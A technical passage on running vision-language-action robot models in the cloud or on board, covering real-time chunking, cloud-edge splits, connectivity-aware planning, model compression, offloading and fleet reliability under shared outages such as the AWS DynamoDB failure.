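A chunk that arrives on time can still make an arm jerk. For example, the old chunk may take the gripper over an obstacle while the new one, computed from a later image, takes it underneath. Switching halfway causes a violent change of direction, and averaging the two paths may send the gripper into the obstacle.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, introduced a method called real-time chunking to prevent this. It works with models such as π0.5 that start from random numbers and refine them into movements over several steps, and it needs no retraining. In Physical Intelligence's version, each chunk has 50 movements of 20 milliseconds, and one cycle runs like this:

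1. The robot carries out at least 25 movements after sending its previous request. It then sends a new one with the latest images and the unused remainder of the current chunk.
2. The software predicts the coming delay. To be cautious, it takes the longest of the last ten delays.
3. It freezes the movements that the robot will carry out during that delay. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, these are the first 15 of the new chunk.
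4. The model generates the rest. At every refinement step, a correction pulls the new chunk towards the old one, strongly at first and then more and more weakly.
5. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it arrives, at the movement due at that moment, and records the actual delay for the next prediction.

The researchers compare this to inpainting, in which an image model fills in a missing part of a picture so that it fits the rest. The strength of the pull depends on a movement's position $i$ in the new chunk, counted from zero. The frozen movements have a weight of 1, and movements beyond the end of the old chunk have a weight of zero. In between, the weight is

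$$w = \frac{c\,(e^{c}-1)}{e-1}, \qquad c = \frac{m-i}{m-d+1}$$

Here $d$ is the delay counted in movements, and $m$ is the number of movements left in the old chunk when the robot sends the request. With $d = 15$ and $m = 25$, the weight is 0.78 at position 15, 0.15 at position 20 and zero from position 25 on, where the model can respond freely to the new images.

The method requires $d$ to be no larger than either $m$ or $50 - m$, so the delay can take up at most half a chunk, or 500 milliseconds in this set-up. The corrections also add to the delay by raising the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

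Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six tasks with two-armed robots, including folding shirts, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. They added 0, 100 or 200 milliseconds to the normal delay. Robots using real-time chunking completed the tasks equally fast at all three settings, whereas robots that stopped between chunks slowed as the delay grew. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms shake so much at the longer delays that they triggered the robots' protective stop.

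The robots also finished sooner than the ones that paused, even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, so smoother motion seems to have prevented mistakes. The experiment covered 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time. It shows that the method can cope with a long delay, but the GPU was in the same building and the added delay was constant, so it did not test the erratic delays of a mobile network.

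### Dividing a model between the data centre and the robot

Early cloud-controlled VLAs had no such reserve of movements. RT-2, which Google presented in 2023, ran on a cloud service that the robots queried. Its largest version, with 55 billion parameters, produced only one to three commands a second, and a 5-billion-parameter version produced about five.

The original *Gemini Robotics* sent the robot's motors 50 commands a second, although most of the model ran in a data centre. Google's engineers distilled Gemini Robotics-ER, a model that reasons about physical scenes, by training a smaller model to reproduce its outputs. This and other optimisations cut the cloud model's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. Going from an image to a chunk of commands took 250 milliseconds in total, which left roughly 90 for the decoder on the robot and everything else outside the cloud.

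Fifty commands a second let the arm move smoothly, but this does not mean that the robot takes account of 50 new images a second. If someone moves the lunch bag, about a quarter of a second passes before a chunk based on its new position is ready.

*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, published in August 2026, describes CloudEdgeVLA, a system that divides the work so that outdated cloud results do less harm. A 7-billion-parameter backbone runs in the cloud. A small network near the robot combines the backbone's latest result with a current camera image and outputs the movements.

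The training method prepares both parts for delay. For each moment in a human demonstration, the software picks the current image and a second one from up to 20 steps earlier. The backbone processes both. The local network then predicts the demonstrator's movement twice, once from each of the backbone's results, but with the current image both times. Training reduces the combined error:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,|\hat{a}_{\text{fresh}} - a| + \lambda\,|\hat{a}_{\text{stale}} - a|$$

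Here $a$ is the demonstrated movement, and the other two symbols are the predictions based on the fresh and the old cloud result. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows during the first part of training. An old image doesn't reliably show where the gripper is now, but it still shows which object the task involves. Training therefore tends to make the backbone pass on information that stays valid, such as the goal, and leave exact positions to the local network.

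The researchers tested the system on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in four groups of ten. They drew each delay at random between one step and a maximum. VLASH, the strongest competing method at moderate delays, predicts where the robot will be when the movements begin.

| Longest delay | CloudEdgeVLA, success by group | VLASH, success by group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% to 98% | 94% to 100% |
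| 10 steps | 83% to 94% | 46% to 63% |
| 20 steps | 78% to 92% | 5% to 28% |
| 40 steps | 64% to 78% | 0% to 6% |

Bansal and colleagues ran LIBERO at 20 steps a second. At that speed, 40 steps would take two seconds, and the average delay in the last row would be about one second.

CloudEdgeVLA was the only system in this comparison that received a current image from a local camera, but that explains only part of its lead. On one group of tasks with delays of up to 10 steps, it succeeded in 94.2% of attempts with the image and 80.6% without it, against 62.8% for VLASH. Training on old cloud results therefore helps even without a local camera. However, LIBERO's scenes are static apart from the robot's own actions, so old images are less misleading there than they would be beside a conveyor belt or a person.

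In a small physical test, a Franka arm had to put a toy bear into a box. In half the trials, someone moved the target by up to 10 centimetres while the arm was reaching for it. With an extra second of round-trip delay, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 8 of 10 trials when the target stayed still and 7 of 10 when it was moved, while VLASH failed in all 20.

The extra delay was artificial. The local network ran on a workstation with a desktop GPU, so the trial did not show that this network would fit on a mobile robot. During a long disconnection, even the goal from the cloud can become outdated, for instance if someone takes the box away. The researchers recommend time stamps on the cloud's results and a separate local policy for such cases. Keeping the whole VLA on the robot removes this dependence but requires a smaller model.

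The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a more cautious division of work for robots that handle objects. The cloud can do task reasoning, training and non-urgent analysis, while local computers check each movement and respond when a deadline is missed. By that standard, Gemini Robotics gave the data centre an unusually time-critical job.

### Planning a route around poor connectivity

A mobile robot can affect the delay by choosing where it is when it sends a request. In *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (June 2026), Liu, Ohsita and colleagues studied a robot whose cloud model supplies one waypoint at a time. Software on the robot steers it to each waypoint and avoids obstacles. The robot keeps moving only if it receives the next waypoint before it reaches the current one.

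The method first estimates how long a request from a given place $p$ will take:

$$T(p) = T_{\text{up}}(p) + T_{\text{down}}(p) + T_{\text{infer}} + \sigma$$

The method estimates the model's computing time, $T_{\text{infer}}$, as a running average over earlier requests, and $\sigma$ is a margin based on the errors in earlier estimates. It estimates transfer times from a map of signal strength in dBm, where values closer to zero mean a stronger signal. By the paper's formulas, uploading 5 megabytes takes about a tenth of a second at −75 dBm and almost nine seconds at −84 dBm, the weakest signal at which the method allows a request.

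The planner then looks for places between the robot and its waypoint where the robot can send the next request. A suitable place adds no more than four seconds to the trip and is followed by a spot with enough signal to receive the response. The robot must not reach that spot before the response should be ready. The planner picks the suitable place with the shortest total trip. After sending the request, the robot heads for its waypoint again, and the planner favours paths that have good reception and do not arrive too early.

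Liu and colleagues tested this in simulation with a small wheeled robot that drove at up to 0.22 metres a second. They based the signal map on Wi-Fi measurements from a real building, where reception was good near the offices and weak in parts of the corridors. A stand-in for the cloud model returned waypoints after about six seconds. The waypoints were 5, 5.5 or 6 metres apart, and they ran each method 55 times at each spacing.

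| Method | Runs that reached the goal, at 5 / 5.5 / 6 metres | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planned request point | 94.5% / 100% / 100% | Under 1% |
| Same method without the request point | 65.5% / 78.2% / 90.9% | 14% to 19% |
| Request every 10 seconds at most | 78.2% / 94.5% / 98.2% | 7% to 19% |
| Stop at each waypoint and ask | 41.8% / 32.7% / 34.5% | 44% to 49% |
| Route restricted to at least −84 dBm | 0% / 12.7% / 45.5% | 6% to 14% |

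Robots that stopped at each waypoint often got stuck because the waypoint had poor reception. Keeping the entire route within good coverage also failed, because many waypoints lay outside it and the planner found no permitted path. The new method lets the robot cross an area with weak reception as long as it sends its request from elsewhere.

The benefit was largest when waypoints were close together. When they were 6 metres apart, sending a request every 10 seconds worked almost as well as planning the request points, but took about 22 requests per run instead of 15 or 16. Planning did not make successful trips clearly faster, because the robot sometimes had to turn or detour to reach the request points.

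The simulation also gave the planner a perfect signal map, because it used the same fixed signal strengths to plan the route and to decide whether a transmission succeeded. In a real building, people, closed doors and other network traffic change the reception, and the paper leaves such changes to future work. Where coverage is poor, the planner may find no suitable place. After three further failed searches, the robot continues and sends its request from the next spot with adequate reception. If it reaches the waypoint without a response, it stops there and waits.

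## Moving the model onto the robot, and what stays in the cloud

A robot that carries its own model can move without a network connection, but it needs more memory, electricity and cooling, and usually has to use a smaller model.

### What an on-board model costs

A robot's computer drains the same battery as its motors. *Network Offloading Policies for Cloud Robotics* (Chinchali, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) cites a small Nvidia computer that searched 70 images a second for objects and used 10 watts, at a time when consumer drones needed 20 to 150 watts to hover. If a 20-watt drone can fly for 30 minutes, an extra 10 watts cuts that to 20 minutes, before counting the computer's weight. A 150-watt drone with the same flight time loses only about two minutes. A desktop GPU handled 180 images a second but drew 150 watts, as much as the drones at the top of that range needed to hover.

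Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the robot has to shed through metal fins or fans that add weight. A processor that gets too hot slows down, so a model that meets its deadlines in a short test may miss them later in a shift.

Each robot also needs its own computer. Adamopoulos and colleagues served 64 robots with four shared GPUs. Running the model on the robots would instead require 64 computers, each mostly idle while its robot was charging.

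### Making the model smaller

Distillation, which Google used to speed up its cloud model, can also produce a model small enough to run on a robot. Engineers feed camera images and instructions to the large model, the teacher, and record the movements it outputs. They then adjust the small model, the student, until its movements match. The teacher can add training data by supplying movements for situations that no person has demonstrated. But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and having fewer parameters makes it less able to handle rare objects and unusual instructions.

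Quantisation keeps the number of parameters the same but stores each one less precisely. The software divides a group of parameters by a common step size $s$ and rounds the results to whole numbers:

$$q = \text{round}(w/s), \qquad w \approx s\,q$$

Here $w$ is the original parameter and $q$ is the number the computer stores. Suppose the parameters in a group lie between −0.7 and 0.7. With 4 bits, $q$ runs from −7 to 7, so the step is 0.1 and a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. With 8 bits, $q$ runs from −127 to 127, and the same parameter becomes about 0.2315.

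The planning model in the first version of Helix, the system that controls Figure's humanoids, has 7 billion parameters. Its memory needs would be:

| Bits per parameter | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 billion × 2 bytes | 14 gigabytes |
| 8 | 7 billion × 1 byte | 7 gigabytes |
| 4 | 7 billion × 0.5 bytes | 3.5 gigabytes |

The real totals are higher because the computer also stores step sizes, camera images and intermediate results. If every 32 parameters share one 16-bit step size, the 4-bit version grows to about 3.9 gigabytes.

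Smaller files can also make a model faster, since the processor has less data to read from memory. But in *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior* (2026), an attempt to export an 8-bit version of SmolVLA, a small VLA, produced a file whose operations did not run in 8 bits. The study's reference version of SmolVLA also succeeded in only 70% of attempts on one group of simulated tasks, compared with 96% in the model's original publication. An owner therefore needs to test the model on the robot's own computer and software.

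*Fast-VLA* (2026) instead saves memory by having the model's vision-language part process the task once and leave a record that the robot can reuse. In one configuration, the system then used 1.22 gibibytes of memory while running, about 14% of it for that record.

A model running on the robot avoids network delay but may still respond too slowly. *vla.cpp* (2026), which presents software for running VLAs on many kinds of hardware, reports response times of 374 milliseconds for SmolVLA and 1,164 for the larger π0 on Apple's M4 chip. Each π0 chunk lasts only one second, so a robot using that chip would have to pause between chunks. The software had little effect on most models' accuracy. Ten of eleven came within 3.2 percentage points of their reference success rates, but the eleventh fell from 99% to 88%, and the developers had not found out why.

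### How on-board models compare with larger ones

Google presented its first VLA for offline use in June 2025. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) compares it with the flagship Gemini Robotics, which runs mostly in a data centre. In three kinds of test with unfamiliar conditions, the flagship succeeded in 60% to 75% of attempts and the on-device model in about 52% to 74%. The gap was wider when Google used fewer than 100 examples to adapt both models to seven new tasks, such as zipping a lunch box and pouring salad dressing. The flagship then succeeded in an average of 80% of attempts and the on-device model in about 68%.

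Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) describes the two models' performance as similar in generalisation and instruction following. This fits some of the results, but a factory that has to train its robots for a new product would probably care more about the adaptation test. All these figures are Google's own.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports results for the successor on two types of robot that appeared only in the last stage of its training. With the most training data, the model succeeded in 53.3% of attempts on SO101 arms, up from 6.7% for the first version, and in 75.6% on Dexmate robots, up from 33.3%. These figures compare the two on-device models and don't measure how far the new one trails the flagship.

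Google lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as weaknesses of On-Device 2. The flagship model of the same generation can control a whole humanoid, and Parada describes it tying knots with a five-fingered hand that has 22 degrees of freedom.

On-Device 2 builds on technology from Gemini Robotics 1.5, while the flagship model has a newer version, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November. Google tested the new version on more than 200 tasks, and its success rates were 30% to 100% higher, in relative terms, than an earlier model's, according to 智东西's Chinese news report *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Google also reports 96% success on a Mercedes-Benz production line.

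Figure chose on-board computing from the start. Its *Helix* describes the model as the first VLA to run entirely on low-power GPUs inside the robot. A 7-billion-parameter planner and an 80-million-parameter movement model share the robot's two GPUs. *Introducing Helix 02* reports a later demonstration in which a humanoid unloads a dishwasher, puts the dishes away, then loads and starts the machine, all in four minutes. The company says the robot used only its own sensors and had no human help. Neither result includes a larger remote version on the same tasks, so we can't tell what Figure gave up by fitting its model into the robot.

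Controlled comparisons of local and remote control are rare. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), which describes a platform for training and running VLAs, lists one among its most valuable missing experiments. The closest substitute is a simulation in *VLA Handover* (Nishio, 2026), which compared SmolVLA as the robot's own model with π0.5 as the server's. The server model's lead ranged from 13 percentage points on tasks with varying objects to 58 on tasks with many steps. Part of this gap comes from differences between the models other than size.

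### When a robot should ask the server

A robot with a small model can still use a large one for difficult moments. This is called offloading, and it pays when the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than the delay and the transmission:

$$V\,(p_{\text{server}} - p_{\text{robot}}) > C_{\text{delay}} + C_{\text{transmission}}$$

The two values of $p$ are the chances that each model gets the decision right, and $V$ is the loss from a mistake. Suppose a failed grasp wastes 20 seconds. If the robot's own model succeeds 84% of the time and the server's 97%, a request saves 20 × 0.13 = 2.6 seconds on average. The request is worth sending if delay and transmission together are equivalent to losing 0.3 seconds, but not if a congested network raises that to 5. With an easy object, where the chances are 98% and 99%, the request saves only 0.2 seconds, so the robot should act alone.

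Chinchali and colleagues showed in 2019 how a robot could learn such decisions. In their measurements, a laser scanner sent 33 megabits a second over a nearly empty Wi-Fi network, but the receiving computer got only half of that. They blamed the robot software more than the radio link.

Their robot had to recognise faces in a video. For each image, it could run its own model, ask the cloud, or reuse the last answer from either. Reuse makes the decision harder than the formula suggests. One cloud answer may be good for many images of the same person, so a request can help with later images as well as the current one, but it also uses up one of a limited number of requests. The researchers therefore trained a small network to make the choice, by trial and error on a million simulated runs, with penalties for each wrong answer and each use of a model.

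On real video of nine volunteers, the learned policy scored 1.6 times as high as using only the robot's model and 1.35 times as high as relying on the cloud. It scored 1.1 to 1.5 times as high as rules that sent an image whenever the robot's confidence fell below a threshold. These scores combine accuracy with penalties the researchers chose, so different penalties would change them. Chinchali and colleagues also point out that a robot with its own model can always fall back on it if the network fails.

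In Nishio's 2026 method, the server takes over the arm when the robot requests it. The robot has to make that request before its own model makes a serious mistake, because an object dropped out of reach can end the attempt, whereas a wrong label on one image may no longer matter by the next.

The small model starts each attempt. Every half second, software on the robot measures how much the scene differs from those in earlier successful attempts. It also has the small model generate 16 possible chunks of movement and measures how much they differ from one another. If both values exceed their thresholds, the robot opens its gripper and returns the arm to its starting position, and the server model takes over for the rest of the attempt.

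| Simulated tasks | Small model alone | With handover | Server only | Requests saved by handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying objects | 83.8% | 94.4% | 96.8% | 77% |
| Varying goals | 76.3% | 91.0% | 94.0% | 60% |
| Varying layouts | 67.3% | 89.7% | 94.0% | 49% |
| Many steps | 35.0% | 63.6% | 93.2% | 34% |

For the tasks with varying objects, Nishio calculates that one server could support about 12 robots on average instead of 2. That assumes the robots need help at different times. If all of them have difficulty with a new type of packaging, their requests arrive together.

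The method also needs time. Nishio allowed 500 steps per attempt on the tasks with varying objects. At the benchmark's usual limit of 280, handover succeeded in 82.4% of attempts, barely more than the small model alone, at 82.0%. With 500 steps, a timer that called the server after 200 steps did almost as well on these tasks as the failure detector, succeeding in 93.6% of attempts with about the same number of requests. On tasks with varying goals and layouts, the detector had a clearer advantage over the timers Nishio tried.

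Detecting trouble also takes computing power. On Nvidia's GB10 chip, SmolVLA and the detector together took 371 milliseconds per chunk, while the larger model, π0.5, took 229. A robot that could carry a GB10 would therefore get answers sooner by running π0.5 itself. The handover makes sense for a robot whose computer is too small for the large model but fast enough to run the small one with its detector.

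### How Agility divides the work

Agility Robotics, an American company, rents out humanoid robots that work in warehouses and factories. Corpuz and Bogle explained in a conference talk on 26 March 2026, *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, that the company's management software runs in AWS.

In the slides by Bogle and Corpuz, perception, control, skills and models run on the robot. The management service, Arc, assigns tasks and runs workflows, such as moving a sequence of containers. A separate platform manages the robots as computers. It gives each one an identity, monitors it and delivers software, models, calibrations and passwords. It does the same for chargers and safety equipment.

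With this division, the robot's movements don't depend on the network, but Arc's record of what has happened can still differ from the robot's. A humanoid may walk out of Wi-Fi range, put down a container and be unable to report it. Agility's design stores messages near the robot until the connection returns, then reconciles the two records. Until then, the service should show the robot's state as unknown instead of repeating the last report.

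Commands also have to be safe to repeat. If the service sends "move container 14 to the conveyor" and gets no confirmation, it cannot determine whether the command or the reply was lost. Engineers make these commands idempotent, meaning that receiving one twice has the same effect as receiving it once. The robot can check the command's number and ignore a repeat, instead of looking for a container it has already moved.

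Bogle and Corpuz give fast recovery priority over preventing every failure. Availability shows why:

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{time between failures}}{\text{time between failures} + \text{repair time}}$$

A robot that fails every 100 hours and takes two hours to repair is available 98.0% of the time. Cutting the repair to half an hour raises this to 99.5%. To reach the same figure with two-hour repairs, the robot would have to run 400 hours between failures. Agility's engineers say that these practices made their deployments more reliable, but their slides contain no outage figures from before or after.

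Agility's robots run their own models, but other companies may put an edge server in between. Ando, in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, proposes a general division for such systems:

| Place | Functions | Time scale | Authority over movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Long-term planning, fleet learning, simulation | Seconds to days | Proposes plans but has no direct power to stop the robot |
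| Edge server | VLA, local maps, short-term planning, safety checks | Milliseconds to seconds | Approves, changes or rejects proposals |
| Robot | Skills, collision avoidance, motors, emergency stop | Microseconds to tens of milliseconds | Has the final decision on moving and stopping |

Ando, an engineer at Panasonic, wants every VLA output treated as a proposal that expires, for example after 500 milliseconds, so that a late response cannot move the robot based on an old image. The robot can reach the edge server without the internet but still depends on Wi-Fi, so it needs its own way to stop. Ando offers this as a design for others to test and gives no results from robots that use it.

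### What still needs a connection

On-board control prevents late or missing movements, but robotaxis that drive themselves have still stopped when a shared service failed.

Task assignment is the clearest case. A robot can store its next ten jobs and work through them offline, but it won't receive notice if a customer cancels one. If the service reassigns the remaining jobs during the outage, two robots may go for the same container.

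A stored map becomes outdated when someone moves a shelf or closes a road. An offline robot can detect the obstacle when it gets there, but a connected robot could have taken another route once the first robot in the fleet found the way blocked.

Agility uses short-lived identities that it can revoke, which limits what a thief could do with a stolen robot's credentials. But a robot whose identity expires during a long outage must get a new one before the service accepts it again.

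The need for human help may grow. In Nishio's tasks with varying objects, the small model failed in about 16% of attempts and the server model in 3%. If people had to sort out every failure, a fleet using the small model would need them about five times as often.

Safety checks can also make a robot depend on the network again. Google DeepMind recommends combining On-Device 2 with local controllers that prevent collisions and a reasoning model that judges whether an instruction is dangerous. Google's own reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, needs an internet connection, so a customer who wants to work fully offline has to find a local substitute or do without the check on instructions.

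Even robots that do all their computing on board are still trained centrally. For Helix 2.5, Figure trained a base model on a large collection of recorded human behaviour, then tested robots in 30 rented homes they had never seen. Training the base model this way raised the success rate from 8% to 56% with the same task-specific data, according to IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Figure's announcement. A humanoid has to go online to receive such an improvement.

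## Why failures of shared services differ from failures of single robots

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, and each is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If they fail independently, from causes such as flat batteries and jammed wheels, an average of one robot is down at any moment. Now suppose the robots never break but all need a service that is down 0.1% of the time. The average is still one robot, but now all 1,000 stop at the same time, for a total of almost nine hours a year.

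The standard deviation measures how far the number of stopped robots typically strays from its average. For $N$ robots that are each unavailable with probability $p$, it is

$$\sigma_{\text{independent}} = \sqrt{Np(1-p)} \approx 1.0, \qquad \sigma_{\text{shared}} = N\sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 31.6$$

Independent faults partly even out across a fleet, so the standard deviation of the number of robots out of service grows only with the square root of the fleet's size, whereas with a shared fault it grows in proportion to the fleet's size.

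| | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots down | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 31.6 |
| Time with no robot down | 37% | 99.9% |
| Time with more than five down | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| Time with all 1,000 down | Practically none | 0.1% |

Five spare robots would cover the independent faults for all but about five hours a year. They would not help with the shared fault, because they need the same service. On most days, though, nothing is broken in the fleet that depends on the shared service, so it looks more reliable, and a manager who tried both fleets for a month would probably prefer it.

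Real fleets have both shared-service failures and single-robot failures. Most faults among the 96 phone-packing robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* were brief and local, such as a low battery or a joint that had reached its limit. One person can deal with these one at a time, but not with 96 stopped robots at once, and a team of remote helpers has the same difficulty.

### Availability in series and in parallel

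A robot that needs several parts works only while all of them do. Engineers call this a series arrangement and multiply the parts' availabilities to get the availability of the whole. If a robot, its wireless network and its cloud model are each available 99.9% of the time, the robot can work 99.7% of the time (0.999³), which leaves 26 hours of downtime a year. With ten such parts, it can work 99.0% of the time, which leaves 87 hours of downtime a year.

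In a parallel arrangement, any one of several parts is enough, so all of them have to fail before the robot stops:

$$A_{\text{series}} = \prod_i A_i, \qquad A_{\text{parallel}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - A_i)$$

Two servers, each with 99% availability, together give 99.99%. But a backup helps only with the part it duplicates. If the robot reaches those two servers over a network with 99.5% availability, total availability is 99.49%, and a third server would hardly change it. A second network of the same quality would raise the total to about 99.99%.

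Both formulas multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the parts fail independently.

### When the backup fails too

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several units which were counted as independent. The beta-factor model is a simple way to include such faults. It assumes that a share $\beta$ of each unit's failures also hits all the other units, while the rest are independent. If each of two servers misses a deadline with probability $p$, both miss it with probability

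$$P_{\text{both}} = \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^2$$

If each server has a 1% miss rate and a tenth of the failures are shared, the chance that both miss is 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, or about 0.11%, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

| Servers | All miss, independent | All miss, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

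The third server adds almost nothing in the last column, because adding copies cannot push the result below $\beta p$. Cutting the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth helps much more, and brings the figure for two servers down to 0.02%. But $\beta$ is hard to measure because joint failures are rare, and an operator may have no examples to count until the first serious one.

A power failure at one of Google's London data centres on 20 October 2026 was a joint failure of this sort. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the site had two power feeds, a bank of generators and two controllers for starting them, one active and one on standby. Engineers had disconnected one feed for repairs when an underground cable fault cut the other. The disconnected feed still carried voltage up to its open switch. Both controllers took their readings there and ran the same program, which registered a healthy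 supply and never started the generators. The batteries ran out within about seven minutes.

Customers' software then switched to neighbouring data centres, which became overloaded. Overload is a separate weakness of backups. If two servers each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other faces a load of 120%. In London, most virtual machines were back about six hours after the batteries ran out, although the power had returned in less than an hour and a half.

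Placing copies farther apart reduces the risk that they will fail together but does not remove it. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that war damage in Bahrain spanned several of AWS's availability zones, which are groups of data centres kept apart so that one accident cannot disable them all. AWS told customers that it could not restore data held only in that region. A failure at one company can also disrupt another. In June 2025, a Google Cloud failure disrupted some services of Cloudflare, another large internet company, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*.

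### Sending each request to several clouds

A robot that uses several servers in parallel does not have to detect that one has failed before using another. *FogROS2-FT* (Chen, Hari and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that sends every request to several copies of a service and uses the first response to arrive. The system works with ROS 2, a widely used open-source software framework for robots, and requires no changes to the robot's application.

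A small program on the robot intercepts each request, records its unique number and forwards it to all the copies. The program passes on the first response and discards any later ones with the same number. If no response arrives in time, the application may get an empty answer, which it must handle itself.

First-response replication requires a stateless service, meaning one whose answer depends only on the current request. Finding an object in an image meets this condition, but assigning jobs does not, because two copies of the service that can't communicate might give the same job to two robots. This kind of replication therefore suits cloud inference better than a fleet's management service, whose copies must also keep their records consistent.

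To keep costs down, the researchers rented spot machines, spare cloud computers that cost up to 90% less than ordinary ones but can shut down without warning. They assumed that a spot machine runs for 15 hours on average and takes 20 minutes to replace. It is then unavailable for 0.33 / 15.33 = 2.2% of the time, and two machines are both unavailable for 0.022² = 0.05%. The number of copies needed for a target failure rate is

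$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\log P_{\text{target}}}{\log P_{\text{machine}}} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would give one machine here instead of two.

The 0.05% figure also assumes that the two machines shut down independently, as Chen and colleagues state. Cloud companies take spot machines back when demand from full-price customers rises, which can happen in several places at once. If a tenth of the shutdowns hit both machines, they would be unavailable together 0.26% of the time, about five times as often.

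The experiments used two copies, one in California and one in Oregon:

| Task | Source of delay | 99th percentile of response time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an arm's path | Random variation in the planner | 1.4 and 5.5 times shorter in two of three scenes |
| Detecting objects | 100 milliseconds added to the California connection | 3.9 times shorter |
| Outlining objects in images | A competing user on the same server | 2.0 times shorter |

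The largest gain came from running two copies of the path planner and having the robot take the better result, not from surviving a fault. Because the planner searches at random, the two copies' delays are independent, unlike many outages.

In a physical test, a robot arm repeatedly moved an object between two areas while the researchers manually shut down one of the two servers. The arm kept working with responses from the other server, and the system launched a replacement. Two spot machines for this task cost $0.34 an hour, compared with $0.40 for one ordinary machine and $0.80 for two.

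Both regions belonged to AWS, although the software can use several providers. The tests therefore covered a lost server and a slow connection to one region, but not a provider-wide fault. The robot also had only one internet connection, which the researchers named as a remaining single point of failure.

### One connection is never enough on ordinary networks

A companion system, *FogROS2-PLR* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2024), deals with that connection. The paper also proposes an "LSC theorem", which states that a system can have at most two of three properties: latency reliability, a single server (a "singleton") and commodity hardware, meaning ordinary shared computers and networks.

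Latency reliability here means that the chance of missing a deadline can be made smaller than any positive number $\varepsilon$. On commodity hardware, by definition, each connection misses the deadline with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon_0$. A robot with one server and one connection can never get below $\varepsilon_0$, so it isn't latency reliable. It needs either dedicated equipment with guaranteed timing or more than one route. With $k$ independent routes,

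$$P(\text{all late}) = \varepsilon_1 \varepsilon_2 \cdots \varepsilon_k$$

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, so its practical value lies in this product. The paper overstates how fast the product shrinks, because it raises the miss rate to the power of the number of networks times the number of servers. A robot with two networks and ten servers has 20 routes, but they are not independent because they share the same two networks. If each network independently fails 1% of the time, both fail 0.01% of the time, regardless of the number of servers.

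The researchers tested two mobile networks on a 50-mile drive from Sunnyvale to Berkeley, California. A laptop in the car sent camera images over both networks to cloud servers, which detected objects in them. This task stood in for remote assistance.

| Connection | Average response | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 791 milliseconds | 4,829 milliseconds |
| Verizon | 550 milliseconds | 3,208 milliseconds |
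| Both, first response used | 289 milliseconds | 1,303 milliseconds |

The improvement is large, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour still travels 36 metres in 1.3 seconds. Near Fremont both networks slowed down at the same time, probably because of poor coverage at the car's speed. The same hill can block signals from two companies' masts, and two terminals on one satellite network, such as Starlink, would both lose their connection if that network failed.

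A wheeled robot followed a person around an office with good Wi-Fi and 5G reception. Using both networks cut the average response time from 97 to 71 milliseconds and the 99th percentile from 194 to 160. These reductions, 27% and 17%, are smaller than the 36% and 33% the paper reports.

Work from 2026 addresses problems that replication does not solve. Liu and colleagues present their planned request points as an addition to earlier remedies such as replicated services. *ROSA* (2026) describes a system that serves many factory robots from a shared pool of processors. The system lets engineers specify what a robot does when a response misses its deadline or a safety model raises a warning. Engineers have to decide this however many copies of a service they run. All requests in ROSA pass through a gateway, so a factory would also need a backup for the gateway.

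### How redundant automation broke AWS in October 2025

Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to software meant to keep the database reachable.

Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into numerical addresses. Because the machines behind the name change constantly, a program called the Planner keeps writing new lists of addresses. Another program, the Enactor, puts the latest list into effect. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor in separate availability zones, so that updates would continue if one failed. Two of them then got in each other's way:

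1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the list in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer lists. A faster Enactor applied one of them and began to delete lists that were much older.
3. The slow Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The fast Enactor's clean-up deleted this old list, which left DynamoDB's name without any addresses.

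The deletion also left the records in a state that stopped every Enactor from applying another list, so engineers had to repair them by hand. A fourth Enactor would not have helped, since this fault required at least two to be running. Gergely points out in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that Amazon's account does not explain why the slow Enactor was slow.

Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours.

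| Pacific time | State of the region |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's address record is empty |
| 2:25 am | Engineers have restored the record |
| 5:28 am | The management software has regained contact with all physical servers |
| 10:36 am | New virtual machines get their network settings at normal speed |
| 1:50 pm | Customers can launch virtual machines normally |
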